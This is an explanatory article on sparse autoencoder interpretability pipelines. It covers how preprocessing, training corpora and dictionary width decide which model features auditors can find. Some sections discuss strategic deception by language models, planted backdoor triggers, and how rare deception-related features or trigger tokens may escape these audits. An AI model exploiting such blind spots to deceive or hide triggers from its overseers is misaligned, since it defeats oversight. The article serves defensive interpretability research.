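# How preprocessing choices in interpretability pipelines decide which behaviors can be found

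## How a feature dictionary is built and where a feature can be lost

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internals. Since about 2023, one of its main tools has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the internal activity of a large language model to break that activity into parts they can inspect one by one. An auditor worried about deception can use the result like an index, looking up the entries related to deception and checking when they switch on.

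The people who build a feature dictionary make most of the decisions that shape it before anyone uses it. They choose where in the model to read activations, what text to run through the model, which activations to discard, and how many features the dictionary can hold. They make these choices mostly for engineering reasons, such as cost or stable training, but the choices also determine which behaviors an auditor could find.

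### Activations, layers and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second sublayer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. Both sublayers add their output to the token's list, which researchers call the residual stream. OpenAI's GPT-2, a small model released in 2019, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, while Meta's Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token. The numbers a model computes on a given text are its activations. At one token and one place in the model, they form a vector $x$ with $d$ entries.

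Reading such a vector one unit, or neuron, at a time mostly fails. In a small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more properties than it has neurons and gives each property its own direction in the space of activations, a particular mix of many neurons. The directions overlap, but only a few properties are present on any one token, so they rarely interfere much with one another.

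Neurons can mix concepts even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with one on/off neuron and four equally likely contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the prediction loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.82$. If it fires in two, the loss falls to $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, so training favors the mixed neuron.

### The autoencoder

If properties correspond to directions, an activation vector should be roughly a weighted sum of a few of them. The autoencoder has to find both the directions and the weights. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version like this:

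$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder, which turns $x$ into a longer list $z$, with the ReLU function replacing negative entries with zero. The right-hand equation is the decoder, which rebuilds an approximation $\hat x$ from $z$. Each entry of $z$ is one latent. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction, and the columns together make up the dictionary.

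The latents that an autoencoder learns need not match the features that the model represents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) distinguish the directions that the model uses from the directions in the dictionary. They hope that the dictionary contains a close match for every direction the model uses, but training cannot check this because those directions are unknown.

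What training can check is the reconstruction loss $\|x-\hat x\|^2$, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. A wide dictionary can reconstruct well in any number of unreadable ways, so the designer also needs some pressure toward using few latents. One method adds an L1 penalty, the sum of all latent activations times a constant $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal L=\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

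The other common method, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes the trade-off between TopK and L1. L1 pushes every active value toward zero, so the dictionary understates how strongly a feature is present. TopK avoids this, but a latent that is no longer selected gets no training signal. Among later designs, BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) considers these two the state of the art.

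A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take a residual stream of two numbers and three latents with directions $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(0,1)$ and $d_3=(0.6,0.8)$. Let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder, with all biases at zero and $k=1$. Suppose the model represents feature 3 at strength 2 and feature 1 at strength 0.5:

$$x=2\,(0.6,0.8)+0.5\,(1,0)=(1.7,\,1.6)$$

The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each direction and gets 1.7, 1.6 and 2.3. TopK keeps only the 2.3. The decoder returns $2.3\times(0.6,0.8)=(1.38,\,1.84)$, and the squared error is $0.32^2+0.24^2=0.16$. The squared length of $x$ is 5.45, so only 3 percent of it is missing. The reconstruction is excellent by that measure, but latent 1 is zero even though feature 1 was present.

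The L1 penalty can also produce the same outcome. Suppose only feature 3 is present, again at strength 2. The loss $(2-z)^2+\lambda z$ is lowest at $z=2-\lambda/2$, which for $\lambda=0.4$ gives 1.8 instead of 2. At this $\lambda$, the optimal $z$ for a feature of strength below 0.2 is zero.

### What the standard numbers measure

Researchers usually report three figures about a finished dictionary. L0 is the average number of latents active per token; under TopK it is simply $k$. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the reconstruction error with the total spread of the activations around their mean $\bar x$:

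$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb E\|x-\hat x\|^2}{\mathbb E\|x-\bar x\|^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means no better than always guessing the mean. Because the error weights each direction by its variance, FVU can be low even when a weak or rare feature is lost completely, as in the toy case. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that explained variance does not show whether the recovered directions carry the model's behavior, and that L0 does not show whether the chosen sparsity matches that of the data.

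The third figure is the share of dead latents, those that have not activated within a chosen window of tokens. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead after 10 million tokens without activity, whereas *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses 1,000 tokens. A latent for something that appears once in a million tokens is alive under the longer window and dead nearly all the time under the shorter one. The window also affects training, because many designs include an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reduce the remaining error. If the window is too short, this loss could pull a latent away from a rare concept it had correctly learned.

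Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of a dictionary's latents were dead when they took no countermeasures. When they used an auxiliary loss and a better encoder initialization, only 7 percent were dead in a dictionary of 16 million latents.

### The pipeline in order

The pipeline starts with the choice of hookpoint, the layer and component at which to record activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) read the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Reading the residual stream takes less compute than reading the wider MLP layer and should suffer less from features spread over several layers. They chose the middle because they expected to find abstract concepts there. Gao and colleagues recorded activations five sixths of the way through GPT-4, looking for a depth that has many features but has not yet specialized in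 predicting the next token. At Google, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) covered three hookpoints in every layer of the Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2*.

The next choice is the training corpus, the text that the model processes while the pipeline records its activations. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares open dictionaries trained on different corpora. Llama Scope used the public SlimPajama collection, the paper's new dictionaries used the public FineWeb-Edu, and the Gemma and Qwen suites used their companies' own pretraining text. Outsiders cannot check whether that pretraining text ever included a given kind of situation. For chat models, McDougall and colleagues continued training on real user prompts with responses that the Gemma models had written.

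Passage length also limits which features a dictionary can contain. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens, about three sentences, so their dictionaries could not have included features that a model represents only after a long exchange.

Most pipelines alter the activations before training. Templeton et al. and McDougall et al. multiply all vectors by one constant, which changes only their scale. Gao et al. rescale every vector to the same norm, which discards the differences in norm between tokens. To keep training stable, *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) drops vectors with extremely large norms, most of which occur at the first token of a sequence.

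Here, "coordinate filtering" means any removal or rescaling of dimensions, directions or extreme activations before the dictionary is trained. It includes the treatment of massive activations, which are very large values in a few positions that can dominate total variance. The term is not established in this literature, which has no standard name for these steps as a group. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) discusses normalization, norm filtering, whitening and "PC1 bypass" as separate techniques.

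The designer then sets the width (the number of latents) and the sparsity. The table shows how much these settings differed across four well-known efforts.

| Dictionaries | Hookpoint | Change to activations before training | Width | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, middle layer | One constant factor | 1, 4 and 34 million | Under 300 |
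| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 | Residual stream, five sixths deep | Centering, then equal length for every vector | Up to 16 million | Fixed by $k$, several values |
| McDougall and colleagues, Gemma 3 | Attention output, MLP output and residual stream, all layers | One constant factor per hookpoint | 16,000 to 1 million | Targets from 10 to 150 |
| *Qwen-Scope*, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Residual stream, all layers | Removal of extreme-norm vectors | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 |

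The dictionary is then trained from a random starting point, which affects which features it learns. Delisle and Tan cite Paulo and Belrose's finding that two runs on the same Llama-3-8B data shared only 30 percent of their latents.

At this stage the latents are only numbered directions. To label them, researchers run a reading corpus, which may differ from the training corpus, through the model and collect the passages on which each latent activates most. Cunningham and colleagues gave these passages to GPT-4 and asked it to describe each latent. A language model then used the description to predict the latent's activity on other passages, and the description was scored by the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Scores vary a lot within one dictionary. Among the first five latents at one layer, one labelled as responding to the number 5 scored 0.57, and one labelled "actions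 performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

An auditor can't read a million labels, so in the last step a tool ranks the latents and shows only the top of the list. It ranks them by activation strength, by their effect on the output, or by the difference in their activity between two sets of prompts.

### Five ways to lose a feature

A dictionary cannot learn a feature that never fires in the training corpus, however important that feature is to the model on other inputs, because training adjusts the dictionary only in response to the activations it receives. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison by Makelov and colleagues on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model must work out who received an object. Dictionaries trained on the task's own sentences came close to a hand-built reference, while those trained on general text did worse on every test. The general-text dictionaries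 were also tuned less, so the corpus may not explain the whole gap.

Preprocessing can remove a feature from the input. If the pipeline deletes a direction, no latent can learn what lay along it, and if it drops certain tokens, any feature that appears only on those tokens is lost too. The engineering reasons for discarding this information don't show whether it included anything an auditor cares about, which has to be tested.

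A feature can also occur in the data and still get no latent of its own. The number of latents is limited, and training uses them where they reduce error the most, which favors frequent and strong features. Templeton and colleagues report a systematic relation between how often a concept occurs and how large a dictionary must be to resolve it. The clearest evidence comes from artificial data, where the true directions are known. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues summarize, Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, made a few of them common and most of them rare, and trained dictionaries with exactly 3,200 latents. Two leading designs explained up to 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. The best design recovered 43 percent. Real features are correlated and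 nested in ways that these random directions were not, so the percentages do not carry over to language models, although the bias toward frequent features probably does.

Merging is harder to notice. Suppose a model has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". With separate latents, the word "short" activates both and incurs an L1 penalty of 2. If the latent for "short" also includes the S feature's direction, and the S latent switches off on that word, the reconstruction stays exact and the penalty falls to 1 (or to about 1.4 if every direction must have unit length). Chanin and colleagues, whose argument Shi and colleagues restate, found this in Google's Gemma-2-2B, where a latent that tracked words beginning with S fairly well stayed at zero on "short". Checking that latent's top examples would not reveal the problem, because the words it misses are not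 among them.

Finally, the latent may work but have the wrong label, or the tool may never display it. The examples that activate a latent most strongly are a weak basis for a label. In an older study of the language model BERT that Shi and colleagues discuss, human annotators saw a meaningful pattern in the top examples for 80 percent of the model's own coordinates and 82 percent of random directions. An overly broad label can also score well. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "stop" earned a high score.

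These losses differ in how much an auditor can do about them afterwards:

| What happened to the feature | Options that leave the dictionary as it is |
|---|---|
| It never fired in the training corpus | None within the dictionary; a latent for it requires further training on new text |
| Preprocessing removed it | Reading the removed part directly, if the pipeline kept it; a latent requires retraining |
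| It got no latent of its own | Searching the reconstruction error $x-\hat x$, which comes without labels; a latent requires retraining, probably with more width or other text |
| It merged into another latent | Detecting the merger with labelled test cases; separating the two generally requires retraining |
| Its latent has a bad label or stays off the screen | Relabelling on other text, changing the ranking or lifting the filter; no retraining |

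Delisle and Tan give an example from the bottom row. Many of the latents they ranked as important did not recur in a second training run. Excluding a few percent of the latents from the ranking fixed most of this without changing the dictionary. An auditor can also bypass the dictionary and train a probe, a simple classifier, on the raw activations. This works for any feature present at the hookpoint, if the auditor knows what to look for and has labelled examples of it.

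### Text about deception and a model that deceives

Labelled examples of deception are hard to get. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. A model that is mistaken or hallucinates does not meet this definition. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice probably does not either, because it may have learned a reflex without trying to affect what Alice believes. A model told to play a liar is an unclear case.

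Ordinary web text contains many passages about deception, such as crime novels, reports of fraud trials and advice on bluffing at poker. A latent that fires on these passages represents the topic of deception. Templeton and colleagues found latents of this kind in Claude 3 Sonnet and warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

Each step of the pipeline may tend to lose the rare features that would be active when a model itself deceives someone, while keeping the common features for reading about deceit. This could plausibly happen because a model processing web text is predicting other people's words, and may never enter the state it would be in when deceiving someone. But a model might also use the same features for its own lies as for lies in a story, in which case web text would be enough to learn the latents. Smith and colleagues consider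 it an open question whether even reflexive and strategic deception have much in common internally. They also argue that researchers currently lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence, which is why experiments mostly rely on substitutes such as planted triggers and lies told on instruction.

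## Removing dominant directions and extreme activations before training

Coordinate filtering mostly targets massive activations, the few very large values that can dominate total variance. Engineers have good reasons to remove them, and Delisle and Tan show in detail what goes wrong when they are left in. There is much less evidence on whether the discarded part ever contains something an auditor would want.

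### Why one direction holds most of the variance

An attention head must spread a fixed total of attention over the tokens so far, even when none of them is relevant. Trained models put the unneeded attention on an "attention sink", usually the first token of the text. Early MLP sublayers mark the sink by writing very large values into a few dimensions of its vector. Delisle and Tan cite Sun and colleagues, who showed that these values can be nearly the same whatever the text is about.

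A small fraction of such tokens can dominate the variance. As an invented example, suppose ordinary vectors have a total variance of 400, and one token in a hundred has an extra 1,000 along a single direction. The extra adds $0.01\times0.99\times1{,}000^2=9{,}900$ to the variance, so that direction now accounts for about 96 percent of the total. It is the first principal component, or PC1, the direction along which the activations vary most.

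In the middle layers of the ten language models that Delisle and Tan examined, PC1's share of the variance ranged from 70 percent in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B. The share depends heavily on the layer. In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, PC1 holds 5 percent of the variance in the token embeddings, 59 percent after the third layer and 93 percent after the fourth. It stays above 90 percent through the eighth layer and falls to 45 percent after the eleventh. In untrained copies of the model, the share stays near 5 percent throughout, so the dominance comes from training. PC1 is most dominant in the middle of the network, where designers often attach dictionaries.

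The tokens responsible differ between models too. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token of each passage, PC1's share dropped from 97 to 4 percent in GPT-2 and from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-1.4B it only fell from 96 to 92 percent, and in Qwen-2.5-7B from 99.9 to 99.7 percent.

### What a dominant direction does to the headline score

Delisle and Tan use the word "content" for everything perpendicular to PC1. Write $E$ for squared reconstruction error and $V$ for variance. Because PC1 and content are perpendicular, both quantities add up across the two parts, and the fraction of variance unexplained splits neatly:

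$$\mathrm{FVU_{total}}=\frac{E_{\mathrm{PC1}}+E_{\mathrm{content}}}{V}=\frac{V_{\mathrm{PC1}}}{V}\cdot\frac{E_{\mathrm{PC1}}}{V_{\mathrm{PC1}}}+\frac{V_{\mathrm{content}}}{V}\cdot\frac{E_{\mathrm{content}}}{V_{\mathrm{content}}}$$

With $w_1$ for PC1's share of the variance, this becomes

$$\mathrm{FVU_{total}}=w_1\,\mathrm{FVU_{PC1}}+(1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU_{content}}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 0.99888. The dictionary rebuilds PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes. It leaves 33 percent of the content variance unexplained, but that error enters the total with a weight of only 0.00112:

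$$\mathrm{FVU_{total}}\approx 0.00112\times 0.330\approx 0.00037$$

So the dictionary explains 99.96 percent of the total variance but misses a third of the variance outside PC1. The total figure understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of about $1/(1-w_1)$, where $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance. That factor is roughly 890 here and 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B, where PC1's share is 78 percent.

Suppose the dictionary completely misses a feature that carries 1 percent of the content variance. The variance explained would fall imperceptibly in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 99.963 to 99.962 percent, and from 95.3 to 95.1 percent in Gemma-2-2B, where someone might notice. Missing a very rare feature would go unnoticed in both models. A feature that is present on one token in 10,000 and makes up a tenth of the content variance there accounts for one part in 100,000 of the content variance overall, so missing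 it would lower the score by 0.0002 percentage points in Gemma and about 0.000001 in Qwen. PC1 makes the score less sensitive to such a loss, but the score would be too insensitive to detect it even without PC1.

The problem so far is with the score. In training, PC1 affects what the dictionary learns mainly by using up latents. The reconstruction loss is an absolute squared error, so missing a given feature increases the loss by the same amount whether or not PC1 is in the data.

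### Why each training run rebuilds PC1 differently

TopK training limits how many latents are active on a token but puts no price on how large their activations are. As a result, it has many equally good ways to rebuild PC1. Suppose the PC1 part of a vector has length 100, and let $v_1$ be the PC1 direction. A single latent along $v_1$ can rebuild it with an activation of 100. Two latents that point 60 degrees away from $v_1$ on opposite sides can do it just as well. If $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v_1$,

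$$100\,(0.5\,v_1+0.87\,u)+100\,(0.5\,v_1-0.87\,u)=100\,v_1$$

The pair's sideways parts cancel. Another training run can use a different sideways direction, perpendicular to $u$, and then the cosine similarity between any latent in its pair and any latent in the first pair is only 0.25. An L1 penalty would favor the single latent, since the penalty is 100 for the single latent and 200 for the pair, while TopK favors neither.

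The cancellation also distorts the usual ranking of latents, in which researchers set one latent to zero and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Deleting one latent from the pair leaves an error of 50 along PC1 and 87 in an arbitrary sideways direction. The squared error is about 10,000, the same as from deleting PC1 itself, so each latent looks as important as all of PC1. This seems to happen in practice. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, deleting only the sideways parts of the top-ranked latents worsened predictions 88 to 100 percent as much as deleting the latents entirely.

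To see how common the problem is, Delisle and Tan recorded five million residual-stream activations on Wikipedia text from the middle layer of each model, up to Llama-3.1-70B in size. They trained TopK dictionaries on them with $k=64$ and four latents per model dimension. For most models they repeated the training with five seeds, which set the random starting weights and the order of the data. They counted a latent as recurring if another run's dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

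In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents did not recur, compared with about 27 of a random 50. Four other models gave similar results. But in the two Gemma models, which have the lowest PC1 shares, 87 and 92 percent of the top 50 recurred, well above the rate for the whole dictionary.

The latents that jointly rebuild PC1 make up only about 1 percent of the live ones, but they take up much of the top of the ranking, where an auditor would start reading. Delisle and Tan tested the consequences on a simple grammatical behavior, the choice between "is" and "are". They picked five latents from the top 50 and tried to flip the model's choice by editing them. With the ordinary ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. When they excluded latents that point even partly along PC1 and picked five from the new top 50 of the same dictionaries, the success rates rose to 9,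 32 and 4 percent, respectively. These rates are still low, but the useful latents were already in the dictionaries, ranked too low for anyone to try them.

### Training without PC1

Delisle and Tan's main remedy, PC1 bypass, subtracts the PC1 part from each vector, trains the dictionary on what remains, and adds the PC1 part back to the output. In the models with the reversed ranking, the share of top-50 latents that recur rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. The remedy also worked for crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on two sets of activations at once. Auditors can use them to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. For a crosscoder trained on two checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, the share rose from 3 to 93 percent.

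The content reconstruction error fell by 33.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8 to 4.9 percent in the other models. Most of this gap is probably due to differences in how many latents were used to represent PC1. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents point partly along PC1 in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen. On ordinary tokens, the number is about 3 in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B, but 27 in Qwen. Freeing these latents reduced the content error on ordinary tokens by 15 percent in Qwen, 2 percent in GPT-2 and less than 1 percent in Pythia-1.4B.

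It's less clear that the freed capacity goes to concepts that had no latent before. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers for sentiment, news topic and emotion on 20 latents at a time. In every model, the average accuracy across tasks with latents from bypass dictionaries was within one percentage point of the average with latents from standard ones. So for common concepts, bypass mostly changes which latents rank highest. Nobody has run the comparison for rare concepts.

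Bypass also does little to make the dictionary as a whole more stable. With PC1 removed, between 44 and 68 percent of all latents recur in another run, about the same as without bypass. Paulo and Belrose (2025) study this wider instability in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. The 30 percent overlap they found in Llama 3 8B comes from a stricter test, which pairs latents one to one and requires both the encoder and decoder directions to match. In a smaller dictionary for Pythia-160M, 42 percent of latents passed this test. When they trained nine dictionaries on the same data, about 35 percent of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap decreased in wider dictionaries and increased with longer training.

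They found that the latents that fired least often were the least likely to turn up in another run, and that many of the unmatched latents were interpretable, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single dictionary therefore contains only some of the rare concepts it could have. If a concept gets its own latent in one run out of three, and the runs are independent, then training five dictionaries gives an 87 percent chance of finding it at least once. These figures are only an illustration, since no one has measured how often a latent for a model's own deception recurs.

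### Other ways to tame extreme activations

Bypass requires the designer to find PC1 and carry its value separately, while other pipelines use simpler methods. Norm filtering drops vectors whose length is far above the median. Whitening rescales the principal directions to make their variances more equal. Token normalization gives every vector the same length. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries with each method, then undid the preprocessing to compare the errors on the same scale. The table shows results for Qwen-2.5-7B, where the differences are largest.

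| Method | What the dictionary never receives | Content FVU, all tokens | Content FVU, tokens without extreme norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Nothing | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| PC1 bypass | One direction, on every token | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Norm filtering | Everything on the dropped tokens | 253 | 0.34 |
| Whitening | Nothing, but large directions count for less | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Token normalization | The length of each vector | 0.47 | Not reported |

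The 253 means the error is 253 times the content variance. A dictionary trained without the extreme vectors produces nonsense for those vectors, so anyone using it has to apply the same filter. On the remaining tokens, norm filtering matched bypass to within 1 percent in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, but did worse than no treatment in Qwen. Dropping tokens can't solve Qwen's problem, because the reported errors imply that PC1 still holds about 95 percent of the variance among the tokens that pass the filter.

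Whitening should make errors in low-variance directions count for more, which makes it appealing to an auditor interested in weak features, but the version in this experiment probably did this less than standard whitening would. To avoid amplifying noise, it adds one ten-thousandth of PC1's variance to the variance of every direction. In Qwen, the average direction outside PC1 has a variance about 300 times smaller than this added amount. Whitening therefore shrank PC1 and left most other directions at their old relative sizes, which would explain why its results look so much like those of bypass.

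Compared with no treatment, token normalization raised Qwen's content error from 0.32 to 0.47 and made almost no difference in GPT-2. Gao and colleagues trained OpenAI's public GPT-2 dictionaries on normalized vectors. When measured on the normalized scale, the total and content errors of these dictionaries agree to within 3 percent, so the total error is a reliable guide to the content error, at least for these dictionaries.

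*Qwen-Scope*, a large public release of dictionaries, used norm filtering, but its report does not state the cutoff. Delisle and Tan therefore tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm for the Qwen3-8B dictionaries. At an early and a middle layer, each cutoff removed about 0.8 percent of the activations, and PC1's share of the variance fell from over 99 percent to under 3. They had used passages of up to 128 tokens, and one token in 128 is 0.78 percent, so the filter probably removed the first token of each passage and little else. At a later layer, the two lower cutoffs again removed 0.8 percent, but the highest removed nothing and left PC1 with 75 percent of the variance. Without the stated cutoff, an outsider can't tell which of these data sets was used to train the dictionary for that layer.

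### Outlier dimensions and dead latents

Massive activations appear on particular tokens, but some outlier dimensions have a large, nearly constant value on every token. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) connect these dimensions to dead latents. They investigated why identical training settings gave almost no dead latents in GPT-2 but 72 percent in AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures.

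The answer lies in the encoder at the start of training. Before any threshold, a latent's value is the dot product of its encoder direction $w$ with the activation $x$. If $\mu$ is the mean activation, this splits into a constant and a part that depends on the input:

$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\mu + w\cdot(x-\mu)$$

If one dimension is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1, a latent with a weight of +0.01 on that dimension has about 10 added to its pre-activation and fires on every input. With a weight of −0.01, about 10 is subtracted instead, and the latent never fires, so it receives no training signal through its own weights.

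Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by $\gamma=\|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, the length of the mean vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. If the inputs are roughly Gaussian, the share of latents that start out permanently negative is $\Phi(-C/\gamma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 tokens. This share is one in 100,000 at $\gamma=1$ and 30 percent at $\gamma=8$, and it can never exceed half. TopK can leave more latents dead, because it can exclude a latent with a positive value when others get a larger constant boost on every token. With 8,192 latents and $k=64$, the corresponding formula gives 97 percent dead at $\gamma=8$.

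Across 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, vision, protein and genome models, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents that started out permanently negative and 0.89 with the share excluded by the TopK rule. Training revives some of these latents, but slowly when $\gamma$ is high, because the decoder bias has to learn the mean first.

Their remedy is to subtract the mean at the outset by setting the initial bias to the center of the activations. This cut the share of latents dead at the start from 83 percent to near zero in the protein model ESM3 and from 98 to under 5 percent in AlphaFold3. In ESM3, a centered dictionary of 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentered one with 8,192 latents captured 73. Centering failed in the genome model Evo1, where 4 of 4,096 principal components hold 99 percent of the variance,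 but whitening fixed the problem there.

Centering matters less in practice for language models, since Simon and colleagues could train dictionaries without dead latents for every language model in their collection. It also doesn't remove massive activations. Delisle and Tan subtracted the mean before all their measurements, and PC1 still held up to 99.9 percent of the variance. But centering is the only treatment here that carries no risk for an auditor, because the mean is the same on every input and so can't distinguish an honest answer from a deceptive one.

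### What the discarded part could contain

Bypass removes only the part of each feature's direction that lies along PC1. A feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with PC1 keeps 95 percent of its length, and even at 0.9 it keeps 44 percent. A feature would have to be almost parallel to PC1 to disappear. Norm filtering, by contrast, leaves every direction intact but removes all features on the tokens it drops.

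Removing the first token's vector probably loses little information. These models process text from left to right, so that vector depends only on the first token. If every text begins with the same start marker, the vector is always the same. If the text begins with an ordinary word, the vector varies with that word but can't contain information about a lie the model tells later.

There is no such guarantee for massive activations on later tokens. Delisle and Tan ran models with PC1's value at each token position replaced by its average for that position. This barely affected the predictions of GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and the two Gemma models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, the prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 4.44, so PC1 in that model must carry information that varies with the text and that the model uses. This is most likely information about which tokens serve as sinks, although the experiment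 doesn't establish that.

More direct tests found little recognizable meaning in PC1. Classifiers for sentiment, topic and emotion averaged 38 to 40 percent accuracy when given only the PC1 value, compared with roughly 35 percent for guessing. Classifiers given the full activations reached 79 to 86 percent and did just as well with PC1 removed. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 was nearly a measure of vector length, with a correlation above 0.999. This is decent evidence that an auditor loses nothing on ordinary topics by removing PC1. However, the tests used only short, everyday texts, and none involved a model deceiving anyone, refusing a request or responding to a hidden trigger.

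The closest safety research is about attention to sink tokens, not the vectors a filter removes. *Surgery* (2026) reports that attention sinks behave differently on harmful samples than on refusals. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes experiments in which hidden triggers worked better when placed at sink positions near the start of the text. A norm filter might well drop the vector at such a trigger token. The trigger still has to change what the model writes later, and the vectors at those later tokens would normally stay in the training data. An auditor could therefore find the effect but have no latent for the trigger that caused it.

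*Qwen-Scope* used its filtered dictionaries to classify toxic text in several languages, so filtering clearly leaves some safety-relevant features in place. This result doesn't show whether the removed vectors also contained such features, but anyone with labelled examples could easily check. PC1 bypass removes a single number per token, which a monitor can log and compare between honest and deceptive answers. For norm filtering, researchers would have to keep the dropped vectors and train a probe on them. Nobody appears to have published either test.

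## Which concepts got a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet

A feature can survive preprocessing and still not get a latent, because a large model probably represents more features than any current dictionary can hold. In the best-known study of which concepts get one, Templeton and colleagues checked three dictionaries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet against lists of known concepts. They found that whether a concept had a latent was closely tied to how often its name appears in the training text. Much of the concern that dictionaries miss rare behaviors comes from this study, although it tested only the names of things such as cities and chemical elements.

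### Checking the dictionaries against lists of names

"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested each concept with a short prompt ending in its name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents fired on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a label for each of the five most active latents, and a person judged whether any of the labels singled out the concept. A label about mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman did not count, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" was just enough.

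Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs when asked, and it can name dozens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary has 34 million latents, but they found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. Some information the model can recall therefore had no latent of its own in the dictionary.

To find out what determines whether a concept gets a latent, "Scaling Monosemanticity" tested four categories, with 100 to 200 concepts in each: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. It used concepts whose names are single words with few other meanings, and counted how often each name appeared in a stand-in for the dictionaries' training corpus. The count was a plain text search, so the total for the element lead included some uses of the verb "lead".

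Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, and rarely mentioned ones did not. The larger dictionaries included rarer concepts, and the frequency a concept needed was similar in all four categories. In each dictionary, a concept became more than 50 percent likely to have a latent at a frequency slightly below one over the number of live latents. Rescaling the frequencies by the number of live latents made the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide.

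| Latents | Share dead | Live latents | One over live latents, as mentions per 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 97 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 37 |
| 34 million | 65% | about 12 million | 8 |

Templeton and colleagues speculate that this pattern may come from Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item in a collection is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary's $N$ live latents represent the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest of those concepts has a frequency proportional to $1/N$. This would explain why the threshold falls as dictionaries grow, but not why it is so close to $1/N$ itself.

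### A concept that appears once in 100 million tokens

Suppose an auditor cares about a concept that appears once in 100 million tokens. With 12 million live latents, the threshold is about

$$\frac{1}{12{,}000{,}000}\approx 8.3\times 10^{-8}$$

or 8 mentions in 100 million tokens. The concept falls about eightfold short. It could still have a latent, since the 50 percent point is not a sharp cutoff, but the odds are against it.

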